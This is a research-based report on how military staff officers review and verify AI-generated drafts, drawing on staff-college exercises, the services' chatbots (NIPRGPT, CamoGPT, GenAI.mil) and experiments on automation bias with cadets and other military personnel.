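In a later exercise at Fort Leavenworth, an officer used AI much further outside their own field. For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of an army division, which needed a corps headquarters above it to send intelligence and guidance. A single medical service officer with limited experience of targeting and intelligence collection played the part of that headquarters. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Weist, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the officer used an AI agent to produce damage reports, assessments of the enemy and updates on neighbouring divisions.

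Weist calls the results high-quality, but does not mention a specialist who checked them. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but averaged 20 with AI. One person therefore had nearly seven times as much text to review, much of it in fields they did not know well. The organisers also fed the generated summaries back into the system, so an error from the first day could have carried into the third, by which time the system was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead.

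This was less dangerous than it sounds because a simulated corps is supposed to invent events. A fictional refugee crisis was part of the exercise, not a hallucination. But damage reports had to match what the division had fired at. Weist warns that the same arrangement could lead officers under time pressure to accept machine output uncritically.

Officers outside their specialty can still ask good questions. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student group at Fort Leavenworth that had no intelligence officer and had to work out which of five plans the enemy was following. The group gave Claude 40 successive reports and debated its assessments. The students gave more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment on one of the enemy's routes. An infantry officer can see why that matters without intelligence training, since an army is unlikely to bring heavy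 bridges to a place where it doesn't mean to cross.

The students left Claude's assessment unchanged so that they had a contrary view to argue with. It gave one enemy plan a probability of 60–65% and the plan that the bridges suggested 30–35%. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the exercise's designers had in mind, so readers cannot tell whose weighting was better. But the episode suggests that general military knowledge helps to close the gap. It would probably help least with narrow technical facts, such as how fast a particular vehicle burns fuel.

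Specialists, like the named validators that the captains at Fort Polk recommended, could review the drafts, but non-specialists often turn to AI because specialists are scarce.

### Before or after one's own thinking?

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI. The July game only partly supports this advice. The organisers made the team wait before using Donovan, but the team still anchored on Donovan's plan. The players apparently had no plan of their own to compare it with after the wait. Writing a short list of the available resources before anyone opened Donovan might have helped more than the wait did.

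In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox quote an Army division's operations officer, who said that a staff short of people or experience often finds it easier "to edit than create". They accept that improving a 70% solution takes some creativity, but they worry that a machine draft starts to direct the thinking it was meant to support, particularly under the stress of combat.

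At Fort Leavenworth, the staff doubted the 75% figure because they already had a gut feeling about what should happen, but that feeling was too vague for them to judge whether the figure was right. A written estimate would have helped more and taken a minute.

The Marine students used AI most at the stage when a team has the fewest ideas of its own, which is also when a first draft is most likely to anchor its thinking. Once they had formed their own views, they often found the tool redundant or did not open it. Forming views first may therefore protect a team against a bad draft, but it may also make the team less willing to consider a good one.

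Research outside the armed forces supports the concern about order. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary influenced their ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Shoppers have much less at stake and much less training than staff officers, so the effect may differ in size among officers. Military staffs also rarely have enough time, and *Bias in the Loop* cites a finding that people anchor more strongly on AI advice when time is short.

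A team can also build the analysis together with the machine. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) compared ways of preparing for a negotiation. Participants who received a finished AI analysis put their effort into reading and absorbing it. Those who developed the analysis step by step, choosing which questions to pursue, covered a broader range of issues and found the work less demanding, but they could leave parts of the analysis unfinished. According to the Modern War Institute account, the brigade at Fort Polk did something related. Its officers talked the plan through first, and the AI wrote up what they had said.

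In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Weist and Kepley compared AI and human work on mission analysis, much as the artillery brigade had done for its own task. Fourteen students took about five hours to prepare the briefing the usual way. Two others used AI agents and took two hours, including an hour to set the agents up. The AI briefing was a 60% match for the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. It lacked risk assessments, an omission Weist and Kepley traced to gaps in the agents' instructions. A reviewer with only the AI briefing might not notice this, though it would be hard to miss with both briefings side by side.

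That score treats the human briefing as the standard, so the AI would lose marks for being right where the students were wrong. The students spent a combined 70 hours or so and the AI team spent four, which gives an idea of how much work a full comparison takes.

Students at the Expeditionary Warfare School had learned the planning process by hand before they took the AI elective, and Aich credits this for their ability to find errors. Olson and Yanikov, who teach at Fort Leavenworth, agree in Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that students need a sound grounding before AI speeds up their planning. Their college nevertheless introduces AI early in the academic year to give students time to practise with it. Neither school has published a comparison of students who first learned to plan by hand and students who were introduced to AI early.

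Agreement between people and a machine can be misleading even when they have worked separately. A reply beneath War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), a War College podcast, describes a foreign officer at the college who had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The two teams produced broadly similar results. Wilcox and Metcalf report a different exercise, on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists used Donovan to help draw up a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students did not simply follow the tool, and their proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation. But they did not bring up Taiwan, which was also missing from Donovan's output and from the scenario. The lead facilitator noticed the omission, having seen students leave Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news.

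## What do the services' own chatbots show about everyday checking?

Much of the military's AI drafting happens at office desks, without the instructors who could watch officers handle machine drafts at the staff colleges. Three systems have handled a large share of it: the Air Force's NIPRGPT, which closed at the end of 2025; the Army's CamoGPT; and GenAI.mil, the Pentagon platform that replaced NIPRGPT. Officials have published a good deal about how many people use these systems but almost nothing about how people check the output.

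### NIPRGPT, an experiment about demand

The Air Force and Space Force launched NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet, on 10 June 2024, according to C4ISRNET (2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the chatbot and opened it to airmen, guardians (members of the Space Force), civilian employees and contractors who held the military's standard identity card. People in the other services could also use it. Collen Roller, who led the project, said the team was "literally three guys", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *How Federal Agencies Are Building Secure, Mission-Ready GPTs*.

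Five months after NIPRGPT's launch, the laboratory's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, said people mainly used it to summarise documents, draft documents and help with code. In DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force's experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, she described it as a research experiment that people could practise on until commercial tools overtook it.

The laboratory mostly wanted to know whether people would use such a tool and what the Air Force should buy. Its launch statement listed computing efficiency, resource use and security compliance as the key metrics. Military Times (2024) reports that the laboratory also hoped to find out where AI could save time. Demand was much higher than expected, with more than 80,000 users in three months, and most of them loaded their own documents instead of just asking questions. The laboratory also learned that the military didn't have enough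 computing power, but none of these lessons concerns whether the drafts were right.

The laboratory may have studied this as well. In *Tailoring Generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025), the laboratory's Courtney Klement says its platform gathered data on "user interactions and the impact of AI on decision-making". That could include how people reviewed drafts, but the article gives no results, and none appear to be public. The article ends with a note that NIPRGPT helped create it, but doesn't explain which parts the chatbot wrote or what a person changed.

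### Why code is easier to check than a memo

Errors in code, summaries and drafts are not equally easy to notice. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had its own chatbot built from NIPRGPT's code. Its chief technology officer at the time, Schuyler Moore, said in TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* that programmers could catch errors easily because faulty code soon failed to produce the right output. Some faulty code still runs and gives a wrong answer, but a memo can't be tested by running it at all.

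The command had less success with summaries. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, its staff had so many meetings that they tried to summarise the recordings automatically. The summaries did not help much because each reader considered different things important. Staff later used a language model to direct people to the relevant part of a document. Like the display of sources at GIDE 9, this makes it quicker to compare the model's output with the source.

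Central Command also used AI to sort documents that it might share with others. According to GovCIO Media & Research, the tool marked those it could clear with high confidence so that people could concentrate on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of reading, but if the tool confidently clears a document that should stay secret, people are less likely to catch the mistake because they check those documents least.

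Colonel John Picklesimer, who commanded an Air Force cyber wing, said in May 2025 that he had not personally noticed NIPRGPT making things up. There may have been no fabrications in what he saw, or he may have missed them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI—with Guardrails* reports that he felt more comfortable having it summarise a defined set of data than answer open-ended questions. That seems wise, since a reviewer can check the summary against the data.

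At the same event, Colonel Dennis Katolin of the Marine Corps compared trusting an AI with trusting a colleague who has a good record: "I didn't check his homework. But he's been on the money before." Most offices work this way and couldn't function otherwise. But the record includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and a chatbot's good record on award citations is weak evidence that its fuel estimates are right.

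### CamoGPT and its two descriptions

The Army first deployed CamoGPT in spring 2024. The artillery brigade used it in its targeting pilot, but it is a general-purpose tool. The product page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes it as a prototype that gives users access to a large language model. They can upload documents for the model to draw on, ask questions about a spreadsheet in ordinary language, connect their own software, and share a workspace of files and prompts with colleagues.

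Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, puts the number of CamoGPT users at 75,000, up from the roughly 10,000 that TechTarget reported in October 2024. Its developers hosted open models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training their own. Like NIPRGPT, it was meant to show how people would use it. Isaac Faber, who directed the Army's AI centre, said the purpose was to ask, "What are soldiers actually using it for when we put it in their hands?"

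*Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025), an article for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, describes CamoGPT rather differently, as a machine learning platform for equipment maintenance, logistics and supply chains. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated this description two months later and reported that, according to the Army, CamoGPT was not strictly a generative AI chatbot. Comanse, writing in an Army magazine that August, calls it a chatbot. There seems to be no public explanation for the difference.

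The checks a prediction needs depend on whether it came from a dedicated forecasting program or a language model. Suppose CamoGPT predicts that six of a brigade's radios will fail within 30 days. A reviewer who thinks a forecasting program produced the number would probably check the maintenance records that went into it. One who knows it came from a language model should also ask whether any calculation took place.

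In January 2026 the Army told DefenseScoop that CamoGPT had become a research and development tool again. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) also reports that a separate Army workspace now offers more than 23 approved commercial models for general use.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A pop-up message announced it, which some Pentagon employees took for a hack or a cybersecurity test. Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using it immediately and to use it every day. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, and all three chatbots are allowed to handle sensitive unclassified information. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude until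 it and Anthropic disagreed over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

With three models, users can get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This could help officers review a draft, because they can recompute whatever two models disagree on. But as with the artillery brigade's side-by-side plans, all three could share the same wrong input. Nobody appears to have published how often users ask more than one model.

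The Pentagon's figures for AI use are hard to reconcile. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports department figures from three weeks earlier of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts since GenAI.mil's launch. That averages about 44 prompts per user over 23 weeks, or slightly fewer than two a week. Across all users it averages about 350,000 prompts a day, so at most about 350,000 people can have typed one on an average day.

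Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever tried the platform, though use may instead have risen sharply in June. In September another official gave a clearer breakdown, saying that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count can't exceed the total number of people who have ever used the platform, so the two officials must have been counting differently or using figures from different dates.

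Training has lagged behind use. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) pointed new users to online training the day after the launch, but people who spoke to DefenseScoop about a week later said there was no formal training or comprehensive guide. By June, 50,000 people, or one in 30 of the 1.5 million users, had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. Some of the others may have taught themselves from the online material. By September, the department was offering free live and on-demand courses for each of the three models.

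### What users were told about checking

All three systems came with advice to check the output. Pharathikoune gives the strictest advice, that a subject-matter expert should always review and validate what CamoGPT and NIPRGPT produce. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) makes users responsible for validating whether the output is true and accurate. Comanse recommends always verifying facts from AI and notes that sites such as CamoGPT often carry a disclaimer about hallucinations. GenAI.mil displays a reminder to double-check everything.

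The Army article and the Air Force FAQ can lead to different checks of the same draft. If an administrative clerk uses a chatbot to write a background paper on aircraft fuel, the clerk checks it under the Air Force's rule, while a fuel specialist does so under the Army's advice. The clerk will probably find the clumsy sentences, but the specialist has a much better chance of finding a wrong consumption rate. Neither document explains how to check, for example whether to recompute the figures or trace each one to a source.

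Having an expert check every important draft would take a lot of staff time, but it would be feasible. If one in ten of GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts produced something that needed a check, and each check took five minutes, the checks would take 475,000 hours. That is about 500 of the department's three million people working full time over the same 23 weeks. It would be harder to have the right expert free when someone wants to send the draft.

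No public account appears to show that anyone measured whether users followed the advice. In answer to a question about security, the FAQ says the Air Force logged and audited everything people did on NIPRGPT. Such a log can show when an airman asked for a memo, but it would usually not record the check, which may happen in a word processor, on paper or in the airman's head.

Michael has said that GenAI.mil has "guardrails" and clear written policies, and compared them to the rules for using a web browser at work. Browser rules cover what employees may look for, but they don't help anyone decide whether a draft is true.

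Some users did take checking seriously. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, an infantry corporal describes writing whole standard operating procedures with the tool's help and insists on proofreading and fact-checking the results. He was pleased that the tool had covered things he hadn't thought of, but like the artillery officer at the Marine college, he was probably least able to check those parts. A reservist who had it write 60-day training plans found them passable but generic, and noticed that they lacked the terms used in Army doctrine.

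In the same article, a defence official said that the Gemini tool appeared to draw on stored web pages by default, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turned this off. Google reportedly marks such material with citations, so a careful reader could trace it. But a reader who believed the answer came only from the uploaded regulation would have little reason to check the citations.

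### What has been counted

Almost all the public figures for the three chatbots are usage data, such as the number of users and prompts, user satisfaction, and hours saved. Few, if any, are review data, which describe what people do with a draft before they send it.

| Measure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Users | 700,000 for NIPRGPT, 75,000 for CamoGPT, at least 1.7 million for GenAI.mil |
| Prompts | More than 57 million on GenAI.mil by May 2026 |
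| Hours saved | Examples from officials |
| Satisfaction | Remarks by individual users and officials |
| Edits made to drafts | Apparently nothing |
| Errors found by reviewers | Apparently nothing |
| Drafts sent unchanged | Apparently nothing |
| Time spent checking | Apparently nothing |

In the best-known example of hours saved, Michael imagined an employee who loads all the papers for an annual report to Congress into GenAI.mil and gets a draft in five hours instead of 200. He did not say whether the five hours included checking. Even if they didn't, the tool would be worthwhile, because staff could spend another 40 hours comparing the draft with the papers and still save 155. But if they skip that comparison, some of the time saved comes from leaving necessary reading undone. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the officials' encouragement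 as "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can", which leaves the amount of checking to each writer.

Review data would also be hard to interpret. If an office sent 60% of its drafts unchanged, its staff might be careless, or they might have checked every draft and found most of them good enough. Heavy editing wouldn't prove that staff had checked the facts, since a colonel who rewrites every sentence for style may still miss a wrong date.

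### The lost chat histories

NIPRGPT might have provided some of these data. A researcher could have compared the chatbot's last version of each memo with the one the office sent. If the two gave different dates, for instance, the researcher could have looked up which was right.

The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil appeared and months earlier than planned. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* describes a memo in which the department's data and AI office told staff that they would lose access to their chat histories and workspaces, and that uploaded files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. Users had to save anything critical themselves, although the department had not given them an export tool.

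According to the memo, official products made with NIPRGPT should already have been in the Air Force's files. The finished documents therefore probably survive, but the drafts behind them may not, because users would have had less reason to save a rejected first version. Those who saved whole conversations are unlikely to be typical.

The laboratory or the department may still have a copy of the data, even though users have lost access to it. Klement had said that the laboratory was collecting data on how people used its platform. When DefenseScoop asked about the stored data, a spokesperson said that the department was still finalising its plan and would follow its records policies. No later account of what it did appears to be public. Any logs it kept may contain only times and user names, which wouldn't show how people checked the chatbot's output.

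If a full copy exists, researchers could use it to study up to 700,000 people doing ordinary work, far more than in any exercise. All of them had accepted a login notice that allowed the government to use their data for any authorised purpose, though a formal study would probably need its own approval. If there is no copy, researchers could study GenAI.mil instead, because it also keeps users' chat histories.

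### How headquarters handle drafts now

In public accounts from 2026, headquarters staff say more about where AI should fit into their work than about how they check it. Samuel Canter has served as an action officer (a staff member who does the daily work of a headquarters) at the Pentagon and elsewhere. In his view, in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices, much as they did in 1956. This can be true even with half a million people using AI nearly every day, if they use it to write the same papers faster.

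Canter divides the work into five stages: a requirement, an assignment, analysis, a deliverable such as a paper or briefing, and implementation. Checking isn't a separate stage, though some of it presumably happens when other offices see the paper and object to parts of it. Canter worries that uneven automation will leave teams that depend on each other working at very different speeds. That could weaken review by other offices in particular, because an office that still reads at its old pace may receive several times as many papers from faster ones.

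Canter also writes that software for automating staff work exists, but that there are no shared concepts or guidance for using it widely. Canter thinks too much automation could weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of accountability for decisions.

Michael Perry, an Air Force officer who now works on strategy for the Joint Staff, suggests treating language models as junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) compares models using published tests of qualities such as truthfulness and robustness. These tests could help a headquarters choose a model, but they don't show whether anyone reads the model's work. Perry also counts drafting the annexes of an order among the "low-value but time-intensive writing tasks" that AI could take over. Annexes contain many of the order's routes, timings and quantities, but an officer who thinks of them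 as low-value work may check them least.

Headquarters may also have fewer experienced people to do the checking. In spring 2026 a senior official told a conference that the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" to staff cuts, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The official presented GenAI.mil partly as a way to cope with the losses, and said employees had built 100,000 agents (versions of the AI set up for particular tasks) in about two weeks. An agent that writes the same weekly report for a whole office will repeat any mistake in its instructions every week until someone who knows the subject notices.

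## What do controlled experiments with cadets and soldiers add?

In a controlled experiment, researchers know the right answer, so they can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often people follow it. Records of everyday chatbot use don't include the right answers, so researchers can't use them to count the errors people missed. Researchers have run experiments on trust in AI with American cadets, Israeli military personnel, Australian trainee officers and students at American war colleges. The participants judged aircraft, strikes, approaching strangers and imaginary weapons. None of them checked a plan or an order, so applying the results to staff work takes some care.

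### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To make the groups similar, they included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. Five of the timed rounds were fairly easy and five were harder. In the hardest pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden.

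After answering, a participant usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The participant also read that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The participant then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

Kahn and colleagues based their main results on the easy rounds with AI advice, because participants could work out the right answer by looking carefully. Cadets wrongly accepted the AI's advice, meaning they switched to a wrong answer because of it, in 3.9% of the rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. The paper's measure of wrong rejection, which it calls algorithm aversion, was almost the same for both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

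### What the percentages count

The 3.9% is 20 rounds out of 516, but those 516 include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. The rounds with wrong advice give a better estimate of the catch rate. In those rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets accepted the advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. On either measure, the cadets accepted wrong advice about half as often as the public did.

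The 8.3% covers only changes of mind. A cadet who mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and then got the same wrong answer from the AI, had no reason to switch. The paper does not count that round as automation bias, which makes sense because the AI did not cause the mistake. For a headquarters, though, a person has failed to catch an AI error in both cases.

The paper does not report how often the first answers were right in these rounds, but cadets were right 77% of the time during practice. If they did equally well in the easy timed rounds, and the AI was wrong in half of them, the 516 rounds would divide roughly as follows.

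| | Cadet's first answer right | Cadet's first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (258 rounds) | 199 rounds: 20 switched to the wrong answer, 179 kept the right one | 59 rounds: cadet and AI agreed on the wrong answer |
| AI right (258 rounds) | 199 rounds: cadet and AI agreed on the right answer | 59 rounds: 29 switched to the right answer, 30 kept the wrong one |

On these assumptions, the cadet's final answer matched the AI's wrong one in 79 of 258 rounds (31%), a catch rate of 69%. The 8.3% figure would suggest a catch rate of 92%, so the result depends heavily on the definition used. The 69% is only an illustration, because the timed rounds may have been harder or easier than practice.

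The table also shows why the 44.4% is a poor measure of distrust. The paper counts people as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If all 229 of the cadets' "rejections" were real, they would have turned down about 89% of the AI's correct advice, which is hard to believe. In the table, 199 of the 229 are cases where the cadet and the AI already agreed, and only 30 are real rejections.

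Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If the measure also includes agreement, it can't support their finding that people wrongly rejected the AI's advice far more often than they wrongly accepted it. It also doesn't show whether cadets were better than the public at taking good advice.

It is also hard to call any of these results aversion, because the AI was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. Participants who ignored it completely would have lost no accuracy on average, but they would have scored as averse every time it was right.

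### Was it the training?

The cadets' lower rate of wrong acceptance is the study's most solid result. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and on decisions under pressure may explain it, though they say they can't prove this. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), presents this explanation as a finding, but the study didn't randomly assign any cadets to go without the training, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

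The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public. The academy had selected its cadets, and they were much better at the task. Members of the public were right only 52% of the time during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

The gap remains in the adjusted figures, which allow for practice scores and for people's knowledge and experience of AI. That knowledge and experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Other parts of their education may still have helped.

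The cadets were also volunteers. Of the 529 invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. Those who didn't complete it might have been less careful in the aircraft task. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", and the officers who check orders are usually older and more experienced than cadets.

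Kahn and colleagues see another sign of good judgement in how the cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. (One of the paper's tables puts the cadets' overall switching rate at 14%, about twice the rate in its text, so the comparison is safer than the levels.)

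In this experiment, the advisers labelled tested and untested were wrong equally often, so the cadets who trusted the tested one more were responding to a label that carried no information about accuracy. A staff told that its drafting tool has been validated for orders may also relax its checking. That would be reasonable if someone had tested the tool on orders like the one the staff is checking.

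### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare*, an Israeli study published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, used many more people and a more realistic tool. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to build a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and test it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

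The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, outlines a plan to have participants judge target intelligence that came from either an AI or human analysts. The team wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because they worried about its limits and about who would be accountable.

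*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias. The gap between the AI and the human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), adds that explanations led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

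Neither account gives the size of the gap, so readers can't tell whether the human officers' information raised approval by a few percentage points or by dozens. The abstract calls the evidence of algorithm aversion "strong", but with 2,015 participants even a fairly small difference can be statistically clear.

The accounts also leave out whether the recommendations were right. If participants approved, say, 60% of strikes based on human intelligence and 50% of those based on the AI, they would be warier of the AI, but that would be a mistake only if the AI was at least as accurate as the officers. The study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests, but it doesn't provide a catch rate.

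The same gap makes the result on explanations hard to interpret. Explanations raised approval of the AI's recommendations to the level for human ones, which is an improvement if the recommendations are sound but leads people to accept more errors if they are wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. The staff at Fort Leavenworth who accepted a 75% result after hearing the model's reasons ran a similar risk.

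### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

In both the American and Israeli experiments, people responded to what they were told about the adviser. But *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no detectable response to the AI system. In August and September 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy operate a simulated remote-controlled gun.

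Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, appeared near friendly soldiers. Trainees clicked a mouse to fire, which the rules allowed only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

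Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions, even though the trainees had room to improve. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that trainees watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle but only 29% with the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees apparently made little use of them.

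Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw for themselves over the labels. The researchers had also warned everyone that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore them altogether. The sample was also small, and for the set of clips with the camera, the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have moved a close decision by about ten percentage points in either direction.

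If the warning did cause this, it raises a concern about the reminders that chatbots display, because a warning that covers every output equally doesn't help people decide which ones to doubt. The trainees could at least ignore the labels and look at the stranger's hands, whereas an officer who distrusts a fuel estimate has to recompute it.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more experienced people, but asked about their attitudes instead of testing their judgement. Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, mostly aged 36 to 55, took the survey in October 2023. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something by a list of features, vary the features at random, and work out how much each one changes people's ratings.

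The officers imagined a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions of the technology varied in nine features, including its purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people kept some control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47 when the number killed was highest.

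Officers also trusted AI more when international rules governed it. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." These answers suggest that senior officers take human control seriously and would probably support requiring a person to check every draft, but they don't measure how well these officers would check the drafts themselves.

The West Point results suggest that people's trust in AI may not be closely related to how carefully they check its work. Kahn and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted AI, and the answers did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A survey about trust can't show whether a sceptical colonel will check an order carefully or sign it with little checking at the end of a long day.

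Lushenko argues that similar considerations probably shape trust in AI for battlefield tactics and campaign planning as well as strategy. That may be so, but the imagined technologies in the survey did things like strike targets, relay communications and protect troops, and an officer may feel quite differently about software that writes the supply annex.

### From one aircraft to a long order

In the experiments, most cadets kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it, the Israelis preferred human intelligence, and the Australians relied on what they could see. But the tasks made wrong output much easier to resist than it is in staff work, so these results don't establish that the War College officer who defended a flawed plan because "the machine said it was okay" was unusual.

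At West Point, participants answered before they saw the advice, so wrong advice contradicted anyone who had identified the aircraft correctly and gave them a reason to look again. A reviewer of a machine draft usually has no first answer to compare with the draft. For example, an officer who hasn't worked out a travel time has no figure to check against the one in the draft.

The experiments also directed people's attention to the item they had to judge, whereas an operations order may contain 300 names, times and quantities with nothing to mark the wrong ones. If a reviewer had time to examine only 100 of these, chosen more or less at random, and caught 92% of the errors among them, they would catch about 31% of the errors in the whole order, because two-thirds of the errors would be in items nobody examined. In a long document, the choice of what to check can matter more than resistance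 to bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues distinguish between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Their experiment could test only errors of commission. In staff work, errors of omission would include failing to notice that an AI draft has left out a task from the division's order.

The cadets could also check an aircraft quickly by comparing it with the guide to the three features, whereas checking one line of an order can mean opening an annex, finding the current route and working out a time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. That alone is a reason to expect people doing staff work to accept wrong output more often than the cadets did.

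Half of the advice at West Point was wrong, a far higher error rate than a good draft should have. A modern language model might get 98 of 100 figures in an order right. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Lushenko's officers trusted precise systems most, which is reasonable, but that trust could make them less likely to notice a rare mistake.

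A study of radiologists shows how large this kind of effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

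Those falls are far larger than any in the West Point figures, even though the radiologists were professionals working in their own field. The comparison is loose, because rating a mammogram is harder than identifying an aircraft from a guide and involves more than two categories. But a staff that has used a tool successfully for a month is in much the same position as the radiologists after their first ten cases. Experience helped the radiologists considerably, which supports having specialists check the parts of an order they know best. Even so, the very experienced group misrated more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

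In the Israeli study, people were most reluctant to rely on the AI when many civilians might be harmed. Everybody approving a strike knows that it may kill someone. A wrong departure time can also kill people, but it looks like a clerical detail, so officers who would question an AI's choice of target for several minutes might only glance at its movement table.

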